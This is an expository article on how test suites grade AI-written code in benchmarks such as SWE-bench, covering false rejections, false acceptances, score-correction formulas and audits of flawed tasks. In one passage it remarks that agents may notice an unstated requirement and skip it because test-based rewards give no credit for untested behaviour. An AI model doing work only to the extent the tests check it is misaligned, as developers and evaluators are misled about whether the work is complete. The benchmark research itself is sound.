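# Tests written by language models as graders of AI-written code, compared with human-written tests

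## How does a test suite grade a program, and what do its errors do to a score?

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare language models. The models usually submit far too many programs for anyone to read, so a benchmark needs a grader, which decides whether each program passes or fails. The grader is usually a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the submission and compare what it does with what it should do. A model's score is the share of tasks on which its submission passes.

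Project tests are ones that developers wrote for their own software and that a benchmark later reused. Purpose-written tests are ones that people wrote to grade submissions. Generated tests come from a language model, or from an agent built on one (a program that lets the model run commands and edit files by itself). Models write tests faster and more cheaply than people do, which makes generated tests attractive. Whether they can replace human-written tests depends on how often they pass a wrong program and how often they fail a correct one. Every test suite has these two error rates, whoever wrote it.

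### What a test consists of

Programmers commonly build a test in three parts, which Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, use to organise their study of generated tests: arrange an input, act on it by running the program, and assert what the result should be. Suppose a function called `valid_date` should return True for a real date in month-day-year form and False for anything else. A test for it needs only three lines:

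```
date = "04-01-2025"
result = valid_date(date)
assert result == True
```

The first line sets the input, 1 April 2025. The second runs the function. The third compares the result with the expected value, and the test fails if they differ.

That expected value, True, comes from the calendar. Testers call the source of an expected result the oracle. In other cases the oracle may be the task description, the output of a reference solution (a program that people have accepted as correct), or only the belief of whoever wrote the test. If the writer believed that April starts on the second and put False in the last line, the test would still run, but it would fail every correct program.

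### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) worked out in *SWE-bench* how to grade with project tests on a large scale, and many later benchmarks copy their procedure. They started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) in 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (typically a bug report or a feature request), and that also changed the project's test files. After all the filters, 2,294 tasks remained.

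Jimenez and colleagues split each pull request into two patches, which are files that list lines to add and remove. The test patch contains the changes to the tests, and the gold patch contains everything else and serves as the reference solution. They ran the tests once without the gold patch and once with it. Tests that failed without it and passed with it went on a list named FAIL_TO_PASS. Tests that passed both times went on a list named PASS_TO_PASS; these are the regression tests, which check that a fix doesn't break something that used to work. They dropped any task that had no tests on the FAIL_TO_PASS list.

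The model gets the text of the issue, 195 words on average, and the project's code as it stood before the fix, 438,000 lines on average. It does not get the tests. It writes a patch, and a script then does the following:

1. Reset the project to the version before the fix.
2. Switch to the software environment that fits that version.
3. Install the project.
4. Apply the test patch.
5. Apply the model's patch.
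6. If the model's patch does not apply, try to repair its formatting and apply it again.
7. Run the tests and save the log.

A patch that still does not apply scores zero. Otherwise the script searches the log for every test on the two lists, and all of them must have passed. A test missing from the log counts as a failure. There is no partial credit, so a patch that passes fifty tests and fails one also scores zero.

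The tests check the old behaviour a fair amount, with a median of 51 regression tests per task. They often check the fix itself very little, since 60% of tasks have only one FAIL_TO_PASS test to show whether the model solved the problem. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, add that the script runs only the tests in the files that the test patch touches, so a patch can break a distant part of the project and still pass.

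### Correct programs that fail and wrong programs that pass

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) say that a grader should have outcome validity, meaning that a positive result indicates that the submission did the task. A test suite can fall short of this by passing an incorrect program or by failing a correct one.

A false rejection is a correct program that fails the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. In the issue, a user wanted Pylint's diagram generator to read type hints. The developer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name, although the issue never mentions the name. A model that solves the problem with a function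 called anything else gets an import error before the tests check any diagrams. Such a test is overspecified, meaning that it requires a detail the task description leaves open. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to remove tasks whose tests depended on names first introduced in the gold patch, but they missed this one.

A false acceptance is a wrong program that passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Django, a web framework. The task was to make Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the gold patch first converts the password to text. The project's test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches from various agents passed without the conversion, though they would fail on a numeric password. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric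 passwords, and a strict reader might call a test for them overspecified. When a task description is vague, people will disagree about which of the two errors has occurred.

Yu and colleagues call passing the developers' tests a necessary but insufficient condition for a correct patch. The Pylint case suggests that it isn't always necessary either. Both cases have the same cause. A developer writes tests to check one known change, but the benchmark uses them to judge every change submitted. Such problems are not rare. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that engineers had already screened. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the harder SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the code unchanged, can cause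 either error.

### Measuring the tests themselves

Measuring the two error rates directly requires knowing which submissions are correct without relying on the suite. Finding that out takes skilled people and a lot of time, so researchers often use easier measurements of the suite instead.

The oldest measure of a test suite is line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. A stricter version, branch coverage, requires every condition to come out both true and false. The validity rate is the share of tests in a suite that the reference solution passes. To compute the mutation score, a researcher makes copies of a correct program, puts one deliberate fault in each, and runs the suite on all of them. The faulty copies are called mutants, a test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills. *TestSuiteBench*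 (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) discards every test that fails on the reference solution before counting kills. This is necessary because a test that fails on everything would kill every mutant.

It is easy to assume that a suite with high coverage must have a high mutation score, and the date function shows why it need not. Somewhere in the function is a line for the months with 30 days:

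```
if day < 1 or day > 30: return False
```

Changing `<` to `<=` produces a mutant that wrongly rejects the first of the month. A suite with two tests, one that expects True for 15 April and one that expects False for "04-00-2025", covers the line completely, because it runs the line and makes the condition come out both ways. But the correct function and the mutant give identical answers on both inputs, so the mutant survives. Only a test on the first of the month, such as the three-line test above, can kill it. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this function as its example and reports that a language model tended to pick day 0 and days safely inside the month and to miss the boundary. On one problem in HumanEval-Java, a set of short programming exercises, model-written tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but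 killed only 4% of the mutants.

A test needs a correct check of the output as well as good inputs, and coverage does not measure that check. Deleting the `assert` line from the three-line test leaves its coverage unchanged, but then only a crash can make it fail. Shi and colleagues note that even a test with a wrong expected value, which fails on correct code, adds to coverage.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often test suites trigger faults and how often they detect them. The study took 6,066 faulty programs written by language models and assembled suites from model-written tests until each suite covered as many lines as the whole pool of tests did. These suites triggered 32.9% of the faults, meaning that some input made the faulty program behave differently from the correct one, but they detected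 only 1–2% of all the faults. In the other triggered cases, the program produced the wrong output and the assertion still passed, mostly because the expected value was itself wrong. The study kept only the hardest fault for each task, which makes both percentages lower than they would be for ordinary bugs but does not explain the gap between them.

Coverage is some guide to which model writes stronger tests, but a poor guide to which of a model's suites to trust. Earlier studies of human-written tests found that the link between coverage and mutation score can largely disappear when researchers compare suites of equal size, as can the link between mutation score and the detection of real bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the work with about 100,000 generated tests. Among suites from the same model, the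 correlation between coverage and mutation score was mostly below 0.2. It rose as high as 0.82 when they averaged over each model's suites and compared the models.

A high validity rate doesn't guarantee that a suite is strong either. Egashira and colleagues asked agents to write complete suites for 165 applications from a written specification. The best agent ran Claude Opus 5, and 96.1% of its tests were valid. Those valid tests killed 55.5% of the mutants, so they missed close to half the faults.

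A suite's validity rate and mutation score are only loosely related to its two error rates as a grader. The `get_annotation` tests are valid by the definition above, since the reference solution passes them, but they still fail correct programs. Mutants may be harder or easier to catch than the mistakes that models make. Each mutant in *TestSuiteBench* breaks a single requirement and as little else as possible, while a wrong submission may break several things at once. A mutation score of 55.5% therefore does not mean that 44.5% of wrong submissions would pass.

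### The score formula

Let t be the true success rate, the share of tasks on which a model's program really is correct. Let r be the false rejection rate, the share of its correct programs that fail the tests, and a the false acceptance rate, the share of its wrong programs that pass. The programs that pass are then the correct ones that escape rejection plus the wrong ones that slip through:

**observed pass rate = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)a**

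*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to language models that judge other models' answers. The equation comes from medical statistics, where Rogan and Gladen (1978) used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a test suite rejects 20% of correct programs (r = 20%) and accepts 10% of wrong ones (a = 10%). A model that solves 50 tasks out of 100 scores 45%, because 40 of its 50 correct programs pass and so do 5 of its 50 wrong ones. A model that solves 90 scores 73%, from 72 correct programs and 1 wrong one. Scores can therefore range only from 10%, for a model that solves nothing, to 80%, for a model that solves everything.

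The effect of each error depends on the model's true rate. For a model with a true rate of 90%, false rejections lower the score by 18 points and false acceptances raise it by 1. A model with a true rate of 10% loses 2 points and gains 9. The errors cancel at t = a/(a + r), which is one third here. The score overstates the true rate below that point and understates it above. The same tests can therefore overstate the true rates of one year's models and understate those of the next year's.

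If somebody has measured r and a, the formula runs backwards:

**t = (observed pass rate − a) / (1 − r − a)**

An observed 73% gives (0.73 − 0.10)/0.70, or 90%, as it should. But the correction depends on accurate values of r and a. If r is measured as 25% instead of 20%, the same 73% gives an estimated true rate of about 97%. Choi and colleagues, who work out the uncertainty for the general case, also find that grading more submissions makes the observed rate more precise but does not reduce errors in the measured r and a. A small denominator magnifies both sources of uncertainty.

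They also warn against judging a grader by its overall accuracy. If a model solves 90% of tasks, a grader that passes every program is right 90% of the time, yet it gives every model a score of 100%. The measure that matters is the pass rate of correct programs, 1 − r, minus the pass rate of wrong ones, a.

### When errors change the ranking

Most people read a benchmark for the order of the models more than for the exact scores. Suppose two models have true rates t₁ and t₂ and the grader has the same r and a for both. Subtract one score from the other and the a on its own cancels:

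**observed gap = (t₁ − t₂)(1 − r − a)**

In the worked example the factor is 0.7, so a true gap of 40 points shrank to an observed 28. Gupta and Joshi (2026) call this factor J in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of what grading errors do when developers train models on the verdicts. As long as J is above zero, the better model keeps the higher expected score. At zero, all models have the same expected score. Below zero the order reverses, but that would require a suite to pass wrong programs more often than correct ones.

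Even when a test suite's errors preserve the order of scores on average, a single evaluation can get the order wrong. With 500 tasks, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points from random sampling alone. The suite's errors shrink the gaps between scores without shrinking this standard error. When J is 0.7, a true lead of 4 points shrinks to 2.8, which chance can hide more easily.

All this assumed the same error rates for both models. Now let model A have a true rate of 60% and a false rejection rate of 25%, and model B a true rate of 55% and a false rejection rate of 10%, with a = 5% for both:

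- Model A: 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 47%
- Model B: 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.05 = about 52%

The worse model scores almost 5 points higher. A smaller difference in false rejection rates would also put it ahead. With B's rate at 10%, A falls behind once its own rate exceeds roughly 17%.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones. Random errors affect correct programs (or wrong ones) regardless of their other properties, while systematic errors depend on some property of the program. Random errors occur at the same rate for every model, so they don't change the models' ranking. Test suites mostly make systematic errors. For example, a suite that requires the name `get_annotation` fails every otherwise correct program that uses a different name, so only models that choose other names lose points.

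SWE-bench tasks come from public code, and OpenAI found that models trained on them were more likely to pass the underspecified ones, because they had information that the issue text leaves out. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1, and the model added it. In the formula, this exposure to the project's history lowered the model's r. A model of equal skill that was not trained on Django's release notes would have scored lower on the same tests.

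False acceptance rates also differ between models, if the results in *SWE-ABS* are right. Yu and colleagues added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified and regraded the top 30 agents. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell less, from 77.4% to 65.4%, and moved from second place to first.

Over all 30 agents, the new tests failed 19.78% of the patches that had passed before. This is a share of the patches that passed, so it is different from a, which is the share of wrong patches that pass. If the stricter tests are always right and the original ones never failed a correct patch, then 37.8% of the leader's patches were wrong. Wrong patches worth 16.6 percentage points passed the original tests, so the leader's a under those tests was about 44%. The same calculation gives about 35% for the runner-up,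 and both values are well above 19.78%.

The conclusion depends heavily on that supposition, however. A language model wrote the stricter tests. If some of them are overspecified, part of the leader's fall comes from the new tests rejecting correct programs, rather than catching wrong ones that the old tests accepted. The scores alone do not distinguish these two causes.

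## How well do tests taken from real projects grade AI-written code?

Project tests are the natural standard for generated tests to meet because people who knew the software wrote them, but they make many mistakes, both rejecting correct code and accepting wrong code. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found signs of overspecified tests, which require behavior the task description doesn't ask for, in 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) estimated that about 11% of the patches that pass Verified's tests are wrong.

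### Tests that confirm one fix

Django has a form element, `SelectDateWidget`, that lets a user enter a date as a separate year, month and day. Somebody reported that it crashed with an `OverflowError` when a request contained a very large number in any of the three fields. The report became task django-16667 in SWE-bench Verified. The issue text makes clear that the widget should not crash but doesn't specify what it should return instead. The developer's test requires the exact string "0-0-0".

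Suppose a request contains the year 99999999999999999999, the month 12 and the day 1. Two fixes catch the resulting error, but the one that returns "0-0-0" passes and the one that returns the submitted values, "99999999999999999999-12-1", fails. Aggarwal and Hu point out that the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. A programmer who followed the conventions of the surrounding code would therefore fail the task.

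The test was adequate for the developer, who only had to confirm that one choice. OpenAI notes that issues and pull requests often come out of long discussions between contributors and maintainers, so the description, the merged code and the tests do not always match. This hardly matters to the people who took part, but a model that gets only the description has to guess what they agreed on.

A benchmark needs to hide its tests, or models could write code that handles only the tested inputs. *Relic* (2026) treats hidden test instances as fair but hidden requirements as unfair. If a specification requires a program to read any valid JSON file, a grader may use an unseen JSON file. If the specification mentions only JSON and CSV, testing YAML would be unfair. By that rule, a hidden test can fairly use an enormous year but can't fairly require "0-0-0".

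### OpenAI's two audits

The 59.4% of flawed tasks in OpenAI's February 2026 audit is not a rate for SWE-bench Verified as a whole. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and audited the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. In whole numbers, 82 of the 138 tasks had serious flaws:

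- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow, meaning that they enforced a detail of the implementation, like the function name `get_annotation` in the Pylint case.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked for behaviour missing from the description.
- The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had various other problems.

One task comes from SymPy, a mathematics library, where a pull request fixed three separate issues with `nthroot_mod`, a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of these issues, but the tests are wider and cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue in the description and then failed the tests for the other two.

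A test that rejects correct programs makes models fail, so a sample of tasks that a model fails will contain unusually many such tests. If the engineers were right about the 82 flawed tasks, at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The rate would be that low only if the 362 tasks that OpenAI left out had no flaws.

Even this minimum matters for the top of the leaderboard. A model that failed only those 82 tasks would score 83.6%, and the best published score when OpenAI wrote was 80.9%. Models do pass some of the flawed tasks, however. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently helped by its exposure to the projects' history.

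OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks but also takes its tests from project histories. Within eight months, the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited those tasks too and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026.

The July audit started with an automated filter, which examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed those 286 in parallel:

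- Agents based on OpenAI's Codex inspected each project, ran its tests and studied how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

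OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these figures. Unlike the 59.4%, both percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark. But neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so any flaws in those tasks would raise the rate.

The "broken" tasks include some that accept incomplete fixes as well as some that reject correct ones. Three of OpenAI's four categories can make a correct program fail: overly strict tests, descriptions that omit something the tests enforce, and descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour. The fourth category, tests that check too little, lets incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose it as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%, their largest disagreement. A score on SWE-Bench Pro therefore contains errors in both directions, and OpenAI's total can't be used to tell which is larger.

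### Finding overspecified tests by reading them

Both audits needed several engineers for every task. Aggarwal and Hu tried to detect overspecified tests with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which read only the task description and the tests. The models' instructions ask them to imagine competent developers who know the project and have read the description, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every correct fix that these developers might reasonably write pass the FAIL_TO_PASS tests? Each model answers with a score:

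1. The tests check what the description states.
2. The tests add only what a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error.
3. The tests accept one valid choice among several, such as an exact message or a particular order.
4. The tests check how the programmer wrote the fix, for example by calling a private function or a new function that the description never names.

A task counts as overspecified only if both models give it a 3 or a 4. Neither model sees the gold patch, because seeing it might lead a model to treat that solution as the only right one. In a trial on 138 tasks, adding the gold patch changed 5 verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same prompt did.

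Aggarwal and Hu's final check measured the judges' accuracy on tasks that people had already classified. It included 112 tasks with known overspecified tests. Of these, 67 were SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified after all three of its reviewers said the tests might reject valid solutions. The other 45 were SWE-Bench Pro tasks that another group had repaired because their tests were too narrow. The comparison set was 94 tasks that all three reviewers had approved and that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved, using different patches. The judges flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 comparison tasks (4%). Requiring the judges to agree prevented many false alarms, since GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the comparison tasks.

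These good results come from clear cases. Nobody measured the judges' accuracy on borderline tasks, which are common in a full benchmark. The four false alarms also show how hard it is to say that a test is fine. In each, the judges correctly identified a choice that the description leaves open, such as the shape of an array, but nearly all agents happened to choose what the test expected.

Across the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in Pro (35%). The correction formula from the previous section also applies to judges of tests. With the measured error rates, it changes Verified's 23% to about 22%, because the errors nearly cancel. The correction for Pro is less certain because no one has measured the judges' false alarm rate there. They found only 78% of Pro's known overspecified tasks, and if their false alarm rate is also 4%,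 the formula gives about 42%, which would make the reported 35% too low.

Agents fail the flagged tasks in Verified more often than the unflagged ones. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged one. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that no top submission solved and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of them solved. OpenAI drew its 138 tasks from the harder ones, which explains how it could find flaws in 59.4% of them when the rate for the whole benchmark is closer to a quarter.

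Agents solved flagged tasks less often than the rest, and difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap. Harder tasks were flagged more often. The judges flagged 58% of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take more than an hour, but only 13% of those they expected to take less than 15 minutes. Yet the gap remained among tasks of similar length. Agents solved 41% of the flagged quick tasks and 93% of the other quick ones. Among the longest tasks, they solved 16% of the flagged ones and 68% of the rest.

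### Regrading the failed patches

None of this proves that the failed patches were correct. Aggarwal and Hu tested that by loosening the tests and grading the same patches again:

1. They collected patches from the top 30 submissions that had failed at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test but no regression test. There were 2,186 of these, on 108 of the flagged tasks.
2. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the description, the tests, the gold patch and the judges' explanations. It was to loosen only the requirements that the description leaves open, or decline if it disagreed with the judges. It never saw the agents' patches.
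3. They kept the new tests only if at least one still failed on the unfixed code, the gold patch passed all of them, and the patches that had passed before still did.
4. They ran the 2,186 patches against the new tests.

The model loosened the tests for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. 1,331 patches (61%) then passed, including some that clearly should have passed before. In one Django task, a login form had lost the HTML attribute that limits the length of a username. The original test checked for the integer 255 inside the form, but many agents had stored the text "255", as Django does elsewhere, which produced an identical web page. The new test checks the page, and 22 of the 23 patches that Aggarwal and Hu regraded for this task passed.

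But loosening a test lets more patches pass whether or not the original was too strict. To measure this effect, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They also ran both groups of tasks without the judges' explanations and let the model decline.

| Tasks | Instruction to the model | Tasks with loosened tests | Failed patches that then passed |
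|---|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Loosen or decline, with the judges' explanations | 93 | 61% of 2,186 |
| 108 flagged | Loosen or decline, without explanations | 82 | 49% of 2,186 |
| 79 unflagged | Must loosen one requirement | 76 | 29% of 417 |
| 79 unflagged | Loosen or decline, without explanations | 0 | 0% of 417 |

The 29% figure is a reason to be cautious about the 61% figure. Five tasks supplied 96 of the 120 control patches that passed. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of these tasks. In four of the five, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one that the removed requirement had covered. Those patches were wrong but passed the loosened tests. Some of the 1,331 patches on flagged tasks probably passed for the same reason.

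The groups contain different kinds of tasks, so simply subtracting 29 from 61 would be misleading. The contrast is largest among tasks that no top submission had solved, where loosening the tests let through 73% of the regraded patches on flagged tasks and none of the 30 on unflagged ones. With only 30 patches from unflagged tasks, that result could change, but it is consistent with the idea that many supposedly unsolvable tasks have correct solutions that the tests reject.

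One issue proposed that Pylint stop keeping its data in a hidden folder in the user's home directory, and pointed to a standard that puts such data under `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the cache directory instead, and all 30 top submissions failed. All 30 passed with looser tests. However, the new test is too loose, because it would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

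Another weakness is that Claude Opus 5.5 was both one of the judges and the model that loosened the tests. It changed most of the flagged tests and none of the unflagged ones, but this is not fully independent support for the flags, because the same model helped assign them. Running the patches independently checks whether they pass, but not whether they should pass.

If every patch that passed the looser tests were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit. The gains differ enough to affect comparisons between submissions. JoyCode, a coding agent, solved 373 tasks under the original tests, and the mini agent with GPT-5.2 solved 359. JoyCode would gain 33 tasks and the mini agent 60, turning JoyCode's lead of 14 into a deficit of 13. On these figures, the original tests rejected about 8% of JoyCode's correct patches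 and 14% of the mini agent's. As the previous section showed, a test suite can put the worse model ahead when it rejects correct patches at unequal rates like these.

### Why the ranking can still hold

In all, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to ten places. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied a similar defect but found a stable ranking. Ding mainly studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. A program searched the tests for names, file paths and literal values that an agent would need to know. In 25 milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the description didn't state and an agent couldn't infer.

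Build units, the pieces of a project that compile together, failed in 80.6% of runs when their tests depended on a hidden name, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without such a dependency. To check whether the missing names could cause failures by themselves, Ding took the reference solution and withheld one hidden name at a time. The tests no longer compiled in 126 of 128 cases. A single unguessable name can therefore make a whole unit fail, just as the missing `get_annotation` stopped every test in its file.

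But the agents' ranking held when Ding removed the affected tests. Scores shifted within individual projects, and agents that reproduced the original names had an advantage, but the gaps between agents on SWE-Milestone must have been large enough that this didn't change the ranking.

The two findings are compatible because a loss that every agent shares doesn't change their order. In Aggarwal and Hu's data, every submission gains at least 33 tasks, and only the gains beyond that can move one past another. But only 43 tasks separate first place from 30th, so neighbours differ by about one and a half tasks on average, and a small difference in gains is enough to reorder them. Although 28 of the 30 submissions change rank, the order as a whole stays similar. The rank correlation between the old and new orders, calculated from the scores that Aggarwal and Hu list, is about 0.87, where 1 would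 mean no change. Strict project tests can usually separate a strong agent from a weak one, but they are a poor guide to which of two agents with similar scores is better.

The studies also changed the grading in different ways. Ding removed tests, while Aggarwal and Hu gave credit for patches that pass a looser test, including some wrong ones. Their definitions also differ. Ding's 25 milestones involve hidden names and paths, whereas Aggarwal and Hu also count exact messages, orders and values, such as "0-0-0".

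Ding examined four more benchmarks and found hidden details in a third or more of the tasks when the description was a release note or a model's summary, but in almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Yet Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had screened. The difference in definitions probably explains this apparent conflict too. Only 39 of the 117 flagged tasks received a 4, the score that covers hidden names, so a definition close to Ding's would flag at most about 8% of Verified. Screening seems to catch most tests that no outsider could pass but miss many that reject one of several reasonable choices.

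### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench runs only the test files that a pull request changed. To measure the failures this misses, Wang and colleagues ran each project's whole test suite on all 877 patches from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands that had passed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reran suspicious tests 20 times with the gold patch to remove flaky ones, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces.

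On average, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the gold patch passed. In one Django task, a tool changed how the framework encodes session data. The tests in the changed files passed, but a test elsewhere in the project failed because the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. Running the developers' other existing tests lowered the three tools' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average.

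Passing every developer test doesn't prove that a patch is right. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It finds functions that the patches affect and that the developers' tests call directly, then prompts a language model to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the 877 patches. It used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model would probably find more.

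One of them came from SymPy. With automatic evaluation off, creating a point with ordinary coordinates crashed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." CodeStory's patch stopped the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation is off, and it passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff generated a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the gold patch rejects and CodeStory's patch accepts.

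A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches that behaved differently. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the full test suite, although PatchDiff found no difference in their behavior. In total, about 97 patches were wrong, or 11% of the 877. They inflated the tools' scores by about 6.4 points.

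This rate is 11% if all the undecided patches are correct and about 31% if they are all wrong. Yu and colleagues found a rate of 19.78% for newer agents, which falls between the two.

The undecided cases arose because the issues were incomplete, which is also what makes tests overspecified. In one, the user wanted to save a Matplotlib figure to a file without an error. An agent's patch fixed the error, but a reloaded figure no longer had its canvas, the object that draws it on the screen. The gold patch keeps the canvas available, but nothing in the issue settles whether it should.

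*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, classifies such cases by whether the task description required the missing behaviour. If it clearly did, the patch is wrong and the tests were too weak. If the requirement is ambiguous, the description is at fault, and the patch doesn't count as wrong for omitting that behaviour. The method uses all the agents' attempts at the task to decide which applies. One drawback is that agents may notice an unstated requirement and still skip it, because training rewards based on tests give no credit for untested behaviour and agents' instructions often tell them to make as few changes as possible.

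Project tests can accept wrong code, which raises a score, or reject correct code, which lowers it. The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* cut the score of TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code from 78.8% to 62.2%, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests would raise it to 87.8%. Each study corrected only one of these errors, so neither figure is the true success rate.

### Repairing the tests or publishing their faults

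Repairing a benchmark's tests can correct both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a set of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, repaired tests and regraded the same patches. In one task, the original tests required code to convert text from a list of characters to a format called a "binary", although the task description never mentions this conversion. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 that had failed the original tests passed the repaired ones. In another task, a patch removed many instances of an unwanted pattern but left five behind. The original tests accepted the patch because they didn't check that part of the code. The repaired tests checked it, as the description required, and the patch failed.

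A benchmark's makers can also keep the test and add the missing detail to the description. If the django-16667 issue mentioned "0-0-0", the test would be fair. But an agent would then have less to work out for itself, and working out unstated details is part of a programmer's job. *Longtail-SWE* instead removed parts of the description in 56 tasks, using an agent that looked for hints about the implementation. Such removals make a task more realistic only if the tests don't depend on the removed text.

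Most published scores come from tests that nobody has repaired. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes a rule for these: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." Whoever publishes a score would also publish:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- which unstated details the tests require
- what the makers did to keep the tasks out of models' training data
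- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is known to be cleaner.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without describing the benchmark's contents or how anyone had checked it.

OpenAI published the findings of its audits but not the label for each task. Without the labels, outsiders can't check whether the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers found flawed are among the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, or recompute a model's score without those 82. Aggarwal and Hu released their data and code, and Ding released corrected test lists and additions to the task descriptions. A first check need not cost much, since the model calls for Aggarwal and Hu's entire study, including the regrading, cost $138 at list prices.

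The second score would need care, however, because flagged tasks tend to be hard and removing them leaves an easier benchmark. The top submissions solve an average of 88% of the unflagged tasks in Verified, which makes them hard to tell apart on those tasks. A public list of the names and values that hidden tests require could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then pass those tests because they had seen the list.

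## What does it cost to have people write or check the tests, and does it buy better grading?

Benchmark makers can pay people to check tests taken from real projects or to write new ones. Either way, people will disagree about what makes a test fair, and settling those disagreements costs extra. Most published figures are for checking, which takes each reviewer about half an hour per task and removes many but not all bad tests. Tests written for the benchmark did much better in the one direct comparison, but the company that ran the comparison also made those tests.

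### The hours behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python to help create SWE-bench Verified, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers then reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. They scored the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests from 0 to 3, where a 2 or 3 meant that the task was unfit for use. OpenAI discarded every task that any reviewer gave a 2 or 3 or flagged for another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the final 500 from the rest.

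The campaign needed 5,097 reviews, about ten for each task in the finished benchmark. Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) estimate in *SPICE* that the labelling took 2,265 hours, which is about 27 minutes per review, or four and a half hours per task in the finished benchmark. The estimate doesn't include the time needed to train the reviewers and design the scales.

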